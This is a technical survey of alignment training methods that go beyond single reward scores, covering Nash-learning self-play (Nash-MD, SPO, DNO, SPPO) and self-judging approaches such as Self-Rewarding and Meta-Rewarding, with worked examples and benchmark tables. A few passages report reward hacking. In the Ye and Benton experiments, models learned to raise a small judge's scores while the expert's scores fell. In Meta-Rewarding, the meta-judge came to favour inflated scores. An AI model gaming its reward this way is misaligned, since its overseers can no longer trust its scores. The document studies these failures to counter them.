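The Bradley-Terry scores used in RLHF and DPO rank all the answers to a prompt in a single order. But preferences can be cyclic, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No scores can represent such a cycle, because they would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

Psychologists have found inconsistent choices in individual people, though how common real cycles are is still debated. Groups can have cycles even if each member is perfectly consistent. Suppose that people rank three answers as follows:

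| Share of people | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 30% | B | C | A |
| 30% | C | A | B |

If 70% of people prefer answer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A, a reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison would give scores of about 0.13 to A, 0 to B and −0.13 to C. These scores imply that 57% of people prefer A to C, but only 40% do. A model that maximised the score would always answer A, even though most people prefer C to A.

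The alternative is to treat the choice of answer as a game. Two players each choose a probability for every answer, and a player's payoff is the probability that a random person prefers their answer to the opponent's. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their probabilities. Here both players give A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. Someone who always answered A against this mixture would win with probability

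$$0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.5$$

and the result for B or C is also 0.5. No other strategy can beat the mixture more than half the time, whereas always answering A would lose 60% of the time to always answering C.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) give a similar example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* and argue that the equilibrium better represents a varied population. It is also less sensitive to small changes. If the groups made up 34%, 33% and 33% of people, a model that maximised the score would always answer A, but moving one percentage point from the first group to the second would make it always answer B. The same shift would change the equilibrium probabilities by at most two points.

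This makes the reward approach look worse than it is in practice, because RLHF's penalty for leaving the reference model prevents such extreme switches. The equilibrium also has a drawback, because a person who prefers A gets it only 40% of the time. But scores can fail even without cycles. If one answer beats every other, the equilibrium always picks it, while a reward model might not. Suppose A beats B and C 51% of the time each, and B beats C 90% of the time. A reward model trained on equal numbers of each comparison would give B the highest score, because B has the highest average win rate. Munos and colleagues likewise argue that maximising a score can go wrong without cycles, so the case for the game doesn't depend only on how common cycles are.

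The game predates the language-model papers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits an earlier theoretical paper with introducing it to learning from human feedback, and voting theorists have known its solution since the 1960s. The language-model papers mainly added a practical way to approach the equilibrium.

### From an equilibrium to a training method

Training each new model to beat the last one by as much as possible may never settle. In the example, the best reply to a model that always answers A is to always answer C. The best reply to that is to always answer B, and the best reply to that is to always answer A, which restarts the cycle. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the game to image generators, also rejects this approach as unstable and adds a penalty for large changes.

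The language-model methods start from the same kind of small step:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)\,\exp\left(\eta\, w_t(x,y)\right)$$

Here w_t is the win rate of answer y, the probability that the judge prefers it to a fresh answer from the current model π_t, and η sets the step size. This is DPO's ideal result with the current model as the reference, the win rate as the reward and η in place of 1/β. Unlike in DPO, the reward changes as the model's answers change.

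Suppose a model starts by giving A, B and C equally often, and their win rates are 53.3%, 50% and 46.7%. With η = 1, the step raises A to 34.4% and lowers C to 32.2%, although the equilibrium has C at 40%. C starts to win more often only once A has become common. The model can therefore circle the equilibrium without reaching it, and the usual guarantee covers only the average of the models from all rounds. This is a practical limitation because using that average means storing and running every past model.

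Four papers present training methods built around this step: the paper by Munos and colleagues, *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024), *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), and *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024).

| Method | Date | Opponent | How it approximates the step | Judge |
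| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash-MD | December 2023 | A mixture of the current and SFT models | Reinforcement learning on single comparisons | A trained preference model |
| SPO | January 2024 | The current model | Reinforcement learning with the win rate as the reward | Simulated preferences |
| DNO | April 2024 | The latest model, once per round | DPO loss on pairs with a clear winner | GPT-4 Turbo |
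| SPPO | May 2024 | The latest model, once per round | Squared error on each answer's log-ratio | PairRM, a small preference model |

Munos and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, dealt with the circling by changing the opponent. Their method, Nash-MD, replaces π_t on both sides of the step with

$$\pi_t^{\text{mix}}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)^{\eta\tau}$$

where τ is the strength of a penalty for leaving the SFT model. This pulls the model back a little at every step. They prove that the latest model then converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty, and that its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. The proof assumes that the exact win rate of every possible answer is available. The version for language models instead compares one answer from the current model with one from the mixture, and makes the first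 more likely if the preference model favours it.

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summaries, with PaLM 2-L as the final grader. A version with 12.5% of the mixture's weight on the SFT model beat an RLHF model 59.8% of the time, while one that played only against itself won 48.9%. A third version, trained only to beat the SFT model, did so 94.3% of the time but beat the RLHF model only 14.8% of the time, which suggests that learning to beat a weak fixed opponent is a poor substitute for general improvement. The researchers caution that they did not tune the methods carefully, and that they designed the experiments to show that Nash-MD works rather than that it beats RLHF.

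SPO (Self-Play Preference Optimization) showed that a single model can play both sides of the game. Researchers had usually trained two competing models, which takes more compute and is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues point out that the game is symmetric, because one player's win is the other's loss. If two copies start out identical and use the same learning rule, they receive the same feedback and make the same updates, so they stay identical and the second copy is unnecessary. The model can instead produce several attempts for the judge to compare, and each attempt's reward is its share of wins.

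Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on toy problems and simulated control tasks, not on language models. On the toy problems, which had three options and cyclic preferences, SPO found almost exactly the right mixture, while a method with a reward model usually settled on one option. On the control tasks with an ordinary reward, SPO learned at least as fast. But when the researchers randomly reversed some of the preferences, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks, probably because a reward model averages out such noise. This is a concern for language models, whose judges often change their verdicts.

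They also suggest that standard methods could reach the equilibrium on average if developers repeatedly applied them to fresh answers and updated the reward often enough. If so, iterative DPO might already be close to a solution.

### Which loss finds the equilibrium

In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied the losses used in online AI feedback. They proved that IPO on fresh pairs from the current model has its minimum at the Nash equilibrium of the game with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Its average update is also the same as in self-play. DPO on fresh pairs generally leads to a different solution.

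The case of two answers shows why. Let p be the probability that the judge prefers the first answer, and let h now be the first answer's log-ratio minus the second's. The equilibrium is at

$$h = \frac{p - 0.5}{\beta}$$

which is also where IPO's average loss is lowest. DPO's average loss is lowest at

$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the judge prefers the first answer with probability p = 0.9 and β = 1, the target gap is 0.4 for IPO and 2.2 for DPO. If the judge always prefers the first answer, IPO's target is 0.5 and DPO's is infinite. The targets are equal only when the judge has no preference. However, if a single score explains the preferences, DPO on fresh pairs can converge to the ordinary RLHF solution, as its designers intended.

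Online IPO and online DPO scored similarly in Guo and colleagues' human evaluations, at 3.84 and 3.95. Calandriello and colleagues also proposed IPO-MD, which takes its answers from a Nash-MD mixture instead of from the current model alone.

### How DNO becomes iterative DPO

At Microsoft Research, Rosset and colleagues wanted the equilibrium without the difficulties of reinforcement learning. In DNO (Direct Nash Optimization), the model trains in rounds to match the differences between answers' win rates. For answers 1 and 2, with win rates w₁ and w₂ against the latest model, the loss is

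$$L = -z\log\hat z - (1-z)\log(1-\hat z), \qquad z = \sigma(w_1 - w_2), \qquad \hat z = \sigma(\beta h)$$

where h compares the new model with the latest one. If z is close to 1, the second term almost disappears. What remains is −log σ(βh), which is the DPO loss with answer 1 as the chosen answer and the latest model as the reference.

But z can't get close to 1 without scaling, because win rates lie between 0 and 1. With win rates of 0.9 and 0.1, z is only σ(0.8) = 0.69. Rosset and colleagues therefore multiply the win rates and β by the same number, which leaves the ideal next model unchanged. With a factor of 10, z becomes σ(8) = 0.9997. A close pair, with win rates of 0.55 and 0.45, would still give only σ(1) = 0.73, so they drop such pairs.

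In practice, one round works like this:

1. The latest model writes five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo supplies a sixth.
2. GPT-4 Turbo reads all six together and scores each out of six, using a rubric adapted from Self-Rewarding.
3. The developer keeps pairs in which the chosen answer scores at least 5 and the rejected one is at least two points lower, or one point lower if the model in training wrote the chosen answer.
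4. The model trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, along with some pairs from earlier rounds.

This is iterative DPO with a powerful judge and one outside answer per prompt. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude that "a meticulously designed iterative DPO algorithm" could approach the equilibrium for any preferences. Their implementation can't demonstrate that for cyclic preferences, the problem that motivated the theory, because the judge gives each of the six answers a single score, and single scores cannot form a cycle. The theory may still have guided useful choices, such as dropping close pairs.

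The researchers started from Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter Microsoft model. Most runs used about 60,000 prompts over three rounds, and the largest used about 600,000 over six. In the version that kept only GPT-4 wins, they discarded every pair in which the model's own answer was better than GPT-4's.

| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled | Average length | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
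| Starting model | 6.99% | 10.76% | 1,174 | 6.88 |
| SPIN | 16.13% | 16.18% | 1,922 | 7.55 |
| Offline DPO | 18.22% | 19.49% | 1,884 | 7.38 |
| DNO, only GPT-4 wins | 19.21% | 21.61% | 1,795 | 7.46 |
| DNO | 24.97% | 22.59% | 2,228 | 7.48 |
| DNO, ten times the prompts | 34.38% | 33.05% | 2,683 | 6.97 |

The abstract's headline rise from 7% to 33% on AlpacaEval 2 compares the starting model's raw win rate with the final model's length-controlled one. The raw rate rose by 27 points and the length-controlled rate by 22, still a large gain for a model of this size. Two more passes of ordinary fine-tuning had also raised the length-controlled rate, from 10.76% to 15.90%. On MT-Bench, the largest run ended barely above its starting point.

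GPT-4 Turbo wrote the outside answers and graded all the training answers. AlpacaEval 2 also uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge, so some of the gain may reflect that model's preferences.

Comparing DNO with SPIN, which always marks the outside answer as the winner, shows the value of a judge. In DNO's last round, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to its own in 32,400 of about 50,400 new pairs. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the model must be able to learn from such wins. Training without those pairs lowered the raw win rate from 24.97% to 19.21%, which supports their conclusion. After correcting for length, the difference was only one point, so the wins may mostly have taught the model to write longer answers.

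The model got worse at school mathematics under both DNO and SPIN. It scored 63.5% on GSM8K before training, 54.2% after three rounds of DNO, and 44.8% after three rounds of SPIN instead, although Chen and colleagues had found that SPIN raised GSM8K scores.

Another test pooled the pairs from all three rounds, shuffled them and trained the starting model on them in a single pass. The resulting model's length-controlled rate was 18.58%, compared with 22.59% for DNO, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that the order of the pairs matters. However, its MT-Bench score was higher, at 7.70 compared with 7.48 for DNO.

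### SPPO and a much smaller judge

SPPO (also short for Self-Play Preference Optimization) came from Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Carnegie Mellon University. They say they developed it independently of SPO, and added a letter to tell the two apart. The method uses the same step, but takes its logarithm:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} = \eta\, w_t(x,y) - \log Z_t(x)$$

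DPO and DNO remove Z_t(x) by comparing two answers. SPPO replaces log Z_t(x) with the constant η/2. This is reasonable for small steps because a model's average win rate against itself is exactly one half. The loss is then the squared distance from a target for each answer:

$$L_{\text{SPPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \eta\left(w_t(x,y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2$$

With η = 10, an answer that wins 80% of the time should become e³ ≈ 20 times as likely, one that wins 20% of the time should become a twentieth as likely, and one that wins half the time should stay as likely as before. Wu and colleagues consider these separate targets the main advantage of their loss over DPO's, which can make both the winning and the losing answer less likely.

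SPPO used PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, as its judge. Training ran for three rounds with 60,000 prompts and no answers or judgments from GPT-4. Starting from an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, SPPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 28.53% on AlpacaEval 2, a gain of more than 11 points. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached 38.77%. DNO gained about 12 points from a similar number of prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as its judge. The starting models were different, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a useful judge doesn't have to be a frontier model.

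It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the new loss. *S-SPPO* (2026), which keeps PairRM as the judge, lists SPPO's scores beside those of another Mistral model trained with three rounds of iterative DPO using PairRM. SPPO had a length-controlled win rate of 28.53% and a raw win rate of 31.02%, compared with 26.39% and 30.22% for the DPO model. The loss therefore seems to have helped a little, and SPPO's answers were also about a fifth shorter. Wu and colleagues also report that models trained with iterative DPO and IPO tended to score worse on other benchmarks as they were optimized for PairRM's preferences, while SPPO did not.

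*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) offers more direct evidence for dropping the single score. It compares SPPO runs that used two kinds of judge, an ordinary reward model and a preference model that can represent cycles. Under the same settings, the preference model led to higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2. But these were raw win rates, and the preference model may simply have been more accurate on ordinary preferences.

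### Three meanings of self-play

In these papers, "self-play" covers several arrangements. In SPIN, a model plays against an earlier checkpoint of itself, and the checkpoint's answers always lose. In SPO, online IPO and online AI feedback, the current model writes both answers and either can win. SPPO and practical DNO combine the two ideas by comparing answers from one frozen checkpoint with each other in each round, then training a model that should beat that checkpoint.

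Some authors also use "self-play" for a model that both answers and judges its own answers. Wu and colleagues discuss Self-Rewarding under self-play fine-tuning, and *S-SPPO* calls it a self-play method with the model as its own judge. But the answerer and the judge are not opponents, because the judge loses nothing when it gives an answer a high score. The proofs about Nash equilibria require a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so they don't guarantee that these two roles will improve each other.

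### A small judge that learns from a larger one

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, combined self-judging with outside judging. They used a copy of the model in training as the regular judge and occasionally consulted a larger model, which stood in for a human specialist whose time is too expensive for grading every answer.

In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the other, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI alignment experiments, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. Training used no preference pairs, because it relied on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to one prompt and favours those above the group's average.

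The most successful version repeats a cycle:

1. The expert writes detailed feedback on a sample of the model's answers and scores them.
2. The small judge trains to reproduce this feedback and the scores.
3. The model trains on the small judge's scores for a few hundred steps.
4. The expert grades a sample of the new answers, and the judge trains again.

Ye and Benton measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved. The starting model counts as 0%, and training on the expert's own scores throughout, which took on the order of 100,000 graded answers, counts as 100%.

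| How the small judge learned | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the expert's grading instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| From rubrics based on expert feedback | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert grades | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| From training on expert feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

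The method in the first row is the closest to self-rewarding, although its judge stayed frozen. The judge's scores helped at first, but within a few hundred steps the model had learned to raise them while the expert's scores fell. Rubrics helped Qwen3-8B but not Haiku 4.5, which was already a better judge.

The written feedback was essential, because a judge trained only to predict the expert's numerical scores was much easier to exploit. Each time Ye and Benton retrained that judge, its agreement with the expert recovered, but the model was exploiting it again within 200 steps. Updating a judge is therefore not always enough, because what it learns from each update also matters.

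The experiments covered only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. Claude both taught the small judge and measured the final improvement, so 100% means that Claude rated the model's answers as highly as it would have if Claude had graded every answer itself. A human specialist might have rated them lower.

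## Meta-Rewarding: training the judge as well

Self-Rewarding used DPO to train the model to write better answers, but did not train it to judge them better after the supervised stage. In July 2024, a team from Meta, the University of California, Berkeley, and New York University tried to fix this in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*. They expected that if the judging did not improve, the answers would soon stop improving, or the model would learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

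Meta-Rewarding gives the same model a third role. The model writes answers, judges them, and then acts as a meta-judge, deciding which of two judgments of an answer is better. These decisions produce preference pairs of judgments, and DPO trains the model on them just as it does on pairs of answers.

### How two judgments become a preference pair

Each round uses 5,000 prompts. For each prompt:

1. The model writes seven answers.
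2. It judges every answer 11 times with Self-Rewarding's five-point rubric, and the average score decides which answers form the ordinary preference pair.
3. The developer picks the answer whose 11 scores vary most, because that is where the judge is least certain.
4. The meta-judge reads the prompt, that answer, the rubric and two of the 11 judgments. It explains which judgment applies the rubric more accurately and names a winner. It does this for every pair of judgments, in both orders.
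5. The results become Elo scores, and the judgments with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair.

One judgment might give the earlier bicycle-chain answer, with its long introduction, five points. Another might give it four because the rubric reserves the fifth point for answers with nothing extraneous. A competent meta-judge should prefer the second judgment.

Eleven judgments make 55 pairs, so the meta-judge gives up to 110 verdicts per prompt, on top of the 77 judgments of answers. A round can therefore take more than 900,000 evaluations, well over twice as many as Self-Rewarding would need for the same number of answers.

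Asking in both orders exposes position bias, and the method then corrects for it by weighting the wins:

$$\omega_1 = \frac{\text{wins in second place}}{\text{all wins}}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{\text{wins in first place}}{\text{all wins}}$$

A win counts ω₁ if the winning judgment was shown first and ω₂ if it was shown second. If the meta-judge picks the first judgment 70% of the time, ω₁ is 0.3 and ω₂ is 0.7.

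Elo scores are best known from chess. Here they are the numbers ε that maximise

$$\sum_{m,n} B_{mn}\,\log\sigma(\varepsilon_m - \varepsilon_n)$$

where B_mn is the weighted number of times judgment m beat judgment n. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, fitted to judgments instead of answers. A judgment whose score is 1 higher than another's should beat it about 73% of the time.

The meta-judge also tended to prefer long judgments, so the researchers dropped pairs in which the chosen judgment exceeded a length limit.

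### Length control

The judge's liking for long answers needed a separate remedy. Self-Rewarding had always paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Meta-Rewarding instead treats answers with similar scores as equally good and uses length to choose among them. With S_max and S_min as the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt, the two groups are

$$\text{top: } S \ge (1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min}, \qquad \text{bottom: } S \le (1-\rho)\,S_{\min} + \rho\,S_{\max}$$

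The shortest answer in the top group becomes the chosen one, and the longest in the bottom group becomes the rejected one. Suppose the scores run from 3.0 to 4.6 and ρ is 0.4. The top group then starts at 0.6 × 4.6 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 3.96, and the bottom group ends at 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 4.6 = 3.64. With invented answers:

| Answer | Average score | Length in characters | Group | Use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
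| A | 4.6 | 2,900 | Top | Discarded |
| B | 4.4 | 2,300 | Top | Discarded |
| C | 4.0 | 1,500 | Top | Chosen |
| D | 3.8 | 1,200 | Neither | Discarded |
| E | 3.6 | 2,600 | Bottom | Rejected |
| F | 3.3 | 1,900 | Bottom | Discarded |
| G | 3.0 | 900 | Bottom | Discarded |

Setting ρ to 0 would restore the old rule and pair A with G, which would teach the model that an answer three times as long is better. With ρ at 0.4, the pair is C and E, and the shorter answer is preferred. This label is less certain, since the scores of C and E differ by only 0.4 instead of 1.6. If ρ is above 0.5, the two groups overlap, and the chosen answer could have a lower score than the rejected one.

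### Four rounds on Llama 3

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on the judging examples from Self-Rewarding and then ran four rounds of DPO. Only the first two rounds included pairs of judgments. For comparison, they ran Self-Rewarding from the same starting point.

| Stage | Self-Rewarding: AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | ρ | Meta-Rewarding: AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | ρ |
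| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After judging examples | 25.5% | 24.2% | – | 25.5% | 24.2% | – |
| Round 1 | 26.9% | 23.2% | 0 | 27.9% | 25.1% | 0 |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 26.3% | 0 | 32.7% | 27.4% | 0.32 |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 28.2% | 0 | 35.5% | 27.6% | 0.32 |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 27.3% | 0.1 | 39.4% | 29.1% | 0.4 |

The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 22.9%, so the reported gain is 16.5 points. That slightly overstates the method's effect, because 22.9% is the published score. The researchers measured 24.6% themselves, probably because they used a different prompt template. Fine-tuning on the judging examples also raised the score a little before any meta-judging.

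Self-Rewarding accounts for much of the rest. It gained ten points from the common starting point, compared with Meta-Rewarding's 14. This is better evidence for Self-Rewarding than its original paper offered, because the answers stayed at about 2,000 characters throughout. The result also conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' rerun on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the answers grew longer and most of the length-controlled gain disappeared. Meta-Rewarding labels its version of Self-Rewarding "+ LC", for length control, but ρ was 0 until the last round, and the only other control was a 2,500-character limit on chosen answers in the first round. It is unclear why the answers did not grow longer.

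Nearly all of Meta-Rewarding's advantage over Self-Rewarding appeared in the fourth round. After three rounds it led by only 0.6 points. In the fourth, which had no judge training, it gained four points while Self-Rewarding gained 0.6. The different values of ρ used in that round probably don't explain the gap, since Self-Rewarding reached 35.8% with ρ at 0.3, hardly better than its 35.5% at 0.1. However, the researchers report no Self-Rewarding run at 0.4. Chance may explain some of the difference, since a win rate near 37% on 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.7 points.

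The Arena-Hard results give less support. The 95% intervals for the final scores overlap heavily, at 26.8–31.2% for Meta-Rewarding and 25.3–29.5% for Self-Rewarding, and Self-Rewarding was slightly ahead after three rounds. On MT-Bench, Meta-Rewarding ended at 8.29 and Self-Rewarding at 8.03, compared with 8.12 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As with the original Self-Rewarding model, performance on mathematics barely improved.

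The researchers also point out that Meta-Rewarding beat SPPO, which reached 38.8% from the same Llama model with an outside judge. The 0.7-point lead is too small to settle which is better, but matching SPPO without an outside judge is still a good result. In another test, they replaced the model's own judging of answers in the first round with Starling-RM-34B, a larger outside reward model. The trained model scored 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for self-judging. They suspect that Starling preferred long answers.

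### The judge improved less than the answers

If training the judge explains the better answers, the judge should have improved too. The researchers tested whether it had in three ways, shown here as rates of agreement. "SR" is Self-Rewarding and "MR" is Meta-Rewarding.

| Judge | GPT-4, fixed pairs: SR | MR | GPT-4, judge's own pairs: SR | MR | People: SR | MR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
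| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.0% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 55.8% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| After judging examples | 51.5% | 51.5% | 61.7% | 61.7% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Round 1 | 56.5% | 56.5% | 55.2% | 60.1% | 63.0% | 57.7% |
| Round 2 | 52.7% | 55.1% | 54.9% | 61.6% | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| Round 3 | 55.7% | 58.6% | 61.1% | 63.4% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| Round 4 | 53.0% | 57.4% | 64.4% | 64.5% | 61.5% | 63.0% |

The test used 170 fixed pairs of answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on which GPT-4 had given the same verdict in both orders. Self-Rewarding's agreement with GPT-4 fluctuated without a steady gain, whereas Yuan and colleagues had seen their much larger model's judging improve slightly in each round. Meta-Rewarding did better, but its final lead of 4.5 points amounts to fewer than eight pairs. It also ended only 1.5 points above the model that had received no judge training, on a test where guessing would score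 50%.

For the middle two columns, each judge ranked seven answers to a prompt, and GPT-4 compared the highest- and lowest-ranked answers. This is closer to what the judge does in training. Self-Rewarding's judge got worse at first, then improved and finished level with Meta-Rewarding's. The judges from round three produced the labels for round four. At that stage, Meta-Rewarding's judge agreed with GPT-4 more often by 2.3 points, which only weakly explains a four-point difference in the answers.

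Agreement with human rankings peaked after round two, the last round with judge training, and then fell back to about where it began. The researchers attribute the drop to the model having trained on judging its own answers, while the human rankings cover answers written by people. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods in which models evaluate judgments, describes the improvements as slowing down in later rounds, but the improvement in agreement with people actually reversed.

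The meta-judge may well have helped, but the evidence that it did so by making the judge more accurate is weak. The pairs of judgments also added training data, and the researchers did not test Self-Rewarding with an equal amount of other extra data.

### A meta-judge that liked high scores

Judge training stopped after two rounds because the meta-judge had become badly biased. When two judgments gave different scores, the meta-judge picked the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% of the time after one round of training. When the scores were equal, the rate at which it picked the first judgment rose from 48%, which is about chance, to 88%.

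By the second round, those 110 verdicts per prompt mostly sorted the judgments by score. In the bicycle-chain example, the meta-judge would almost always have favoured the five-point judgment, regardless of the other judgment's comments on the introduction. DPO then trained the judge to give higher scores, and its average rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five in two rounds. Answers with nearly equal scores are hard to rank, so the judge's scores became less useful for training.

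The judge also began to give scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions asked for whole points. The researchers consider the fractional scores partly useful because they separate answers that would otherwise tie. But they acknowledge that the drift towards five made good and bad answers harder to tell apart, and they suggest using a finer scale or comparing answers directly.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* criticises Self-Rewarding for leaving the judge untrained, but its own method leaves the meta-judge untrained. A fourth role could judge the meta-judgments, but it would need training too. At some point, something other than the model's own judgments has to check the result. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, published in November 2025, still calls the method unsupervised and reports the same headline gains.

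### Training only where two opinions agree

Most later fixes left out the meta-judge. One group of methods takes a second judgment from within the model and treats disagreement between the two judgments as a warning sign.

*CREAM* ranks the answers by their DPO reward, the log-ratio between two models' probabilities, and compares this ranking with that of the previous round's model. It then trains on each pair both as labelled and reversed, weighting the two directions by how closely the rankings agree. If the rankings agree completely, this is ordinary DPO. If the two directions get equal weight, they cancel out, and the model learns no preference between the answers.

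Two rounds of self-rewarding with a consistency check raised a Llama-3 model's scores on all five tests by 2.6 to 3.8 points. Its GSM8K score, for example, rose from 78.4% to 81.7%. Self-rewarding with the same kind of reward but no consistency check gained about a point or less on four tests and lost a point on GSM8K. The tests have fixed answers, so the gains don't depend on a model judge's scoring.

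Zhou and colleagues use two preference labels from the same round, one from the prompted judge and one from the DPO reward. In plain Self-Rewarding, these had disagreed on about half of all pairs. The method adds a penalty when the two labels differ and at least one has a confidence above 70%. It applies DPO only to pairs where the labels match, and recomputes the labels at each training step. To reduce other biases, it averages the judge's judgments over two prompts and both response orders, and subtracts a length penalty.

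| Starting model | Method | Before | After three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | Self-Rewarding | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Outside reward model | 10.2% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Consistent rewards | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Self-Rewarding | 23.5% | 24.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Consistent rewards | 22.1% | 35.0% |

These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The judge's low accuracy explains why plain Self-Rewarding failed here. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known labels, the judge was right about 50% of the time with Mistral-7B, which is no better than chance, and about 60% with Mistral-7B-Instruct. When the judge and the DPO reward agreed, they were right more often than either was alone.

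No single part of the method explains its success. Zhou and colleagues repeated the last round several times, leaving out one part each time, and the final score fell by 1.1 to 2.5 points. The full round had added 6.4 points. GSM8K and MMLU scores hardly changed.

Agreement is still only a proxy for accuracy. Both judgments come from the same model, so they can share a mistake, and training the model to make them agree makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are correct.

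### Keeping good and bad answers apart

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, studied the preference pairs rather than the judge. As a model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones, so the two answers in a pair become more similar. With Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its original size over four rounds.

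This weakens DPO because raising the probability of one answer and lowering that of a nearly identical one mostly cancel out. The model's internal representations of the two answers also became more similar, which suggests that the gap shrank because the answers were more alike, not because the judge had become worse at telling them apart.

Wang and colleagues therefore take the two answers from different stages of training:

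1. The current model and the original SFT model each write seven answers, and the current model scores them all.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one, and the worst answer from either model becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers.
4. If one of these scores higher than the chosen answer, it takes its place. The current model then trains on the improved pairs.

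Each round of this method trains the model twice, so the researchers compared two rounds with four rounds of Self-Rewarding. Llama-3.1-8B won 29.4% of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons with this method and 19.7% with Self-Rewarding. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.4 and 21.5 respectively. The gains are large, though both methods used examples from GPT-4o to teach the model to judge. The results also suggest that rejected answers need not come from the current model, as they had in iterative DPO. Older mistakes were useful too, perhaps because the judge could identify them reliably.

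### Judging mathematics one step at a time

Self-Rewarding had done little for mathematics, perhaps partly because a single score for a long solution doesn't show where the solution went wrong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model judge each step instead. The model writes six candidates for the next step and compares each with the others. The one with the most wins becomes part of the solution, and the best and worst form a preference pair. If all six tie, the model discards the previous step and tries again from there.

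In a test with GPT-4o as the judge, its comparisons of steps agreed with people's at a rate of 0.88, while its scores for whole solutions agreed at only 0.32. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since agreeing by chance is easier when choosing between two steps than among several scores. But GPT-4o also contradicted itself less often when comparing steps.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, a family of models that Alibaba built for mathematics.

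| Model | Method | Before DPO | After three rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion parameters | Self-Rewarding | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | Step by step | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 72 billion parameters | Self-Rewarding | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| 72 billion parameters | Step by step | 55.9% | 60.6% |

These averages weight all six tests equally, though two are small competition sets, AIME 2024 with 30 problems and AMC 2023 with 40. Six extra correct answers on those two account for more than 60% of the smaller model's gain, and eight account for about 80% of the larger one's. On the other four tests, the step-by-step method gained an average of 2.6 points with the smaller model and 1.3 with the larger, compared with 0.9 and 0.2 for Self-Rewarding. So judging steps seems to help, but by less than the table suggests.

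Here too, self-rewarding did not improve the judge. Training on about 4,200 examples raised the smaller model's accuracy at comparing steps from 57.2% to 92.8%, and after three rounds of DPO, in which the model rewarded itself, it was 92.2%. OpenAI's o1, a much stronger reasoning model, had written the judgments in those examples, and Zhang and colleagues had selected the steps with a reward model trained on a public dataset of labelled solution steps.

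### When a changing judge does harm

All these repairs let the judge change along with the model. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a changing judge with a frozen one, which the original Self-Rewarding experiments had not done. The task was to answer safety-related questions well. The model's "self-reward fidelity" is the share of its own answers on which its verdict matches GPT-5's reference verdict.

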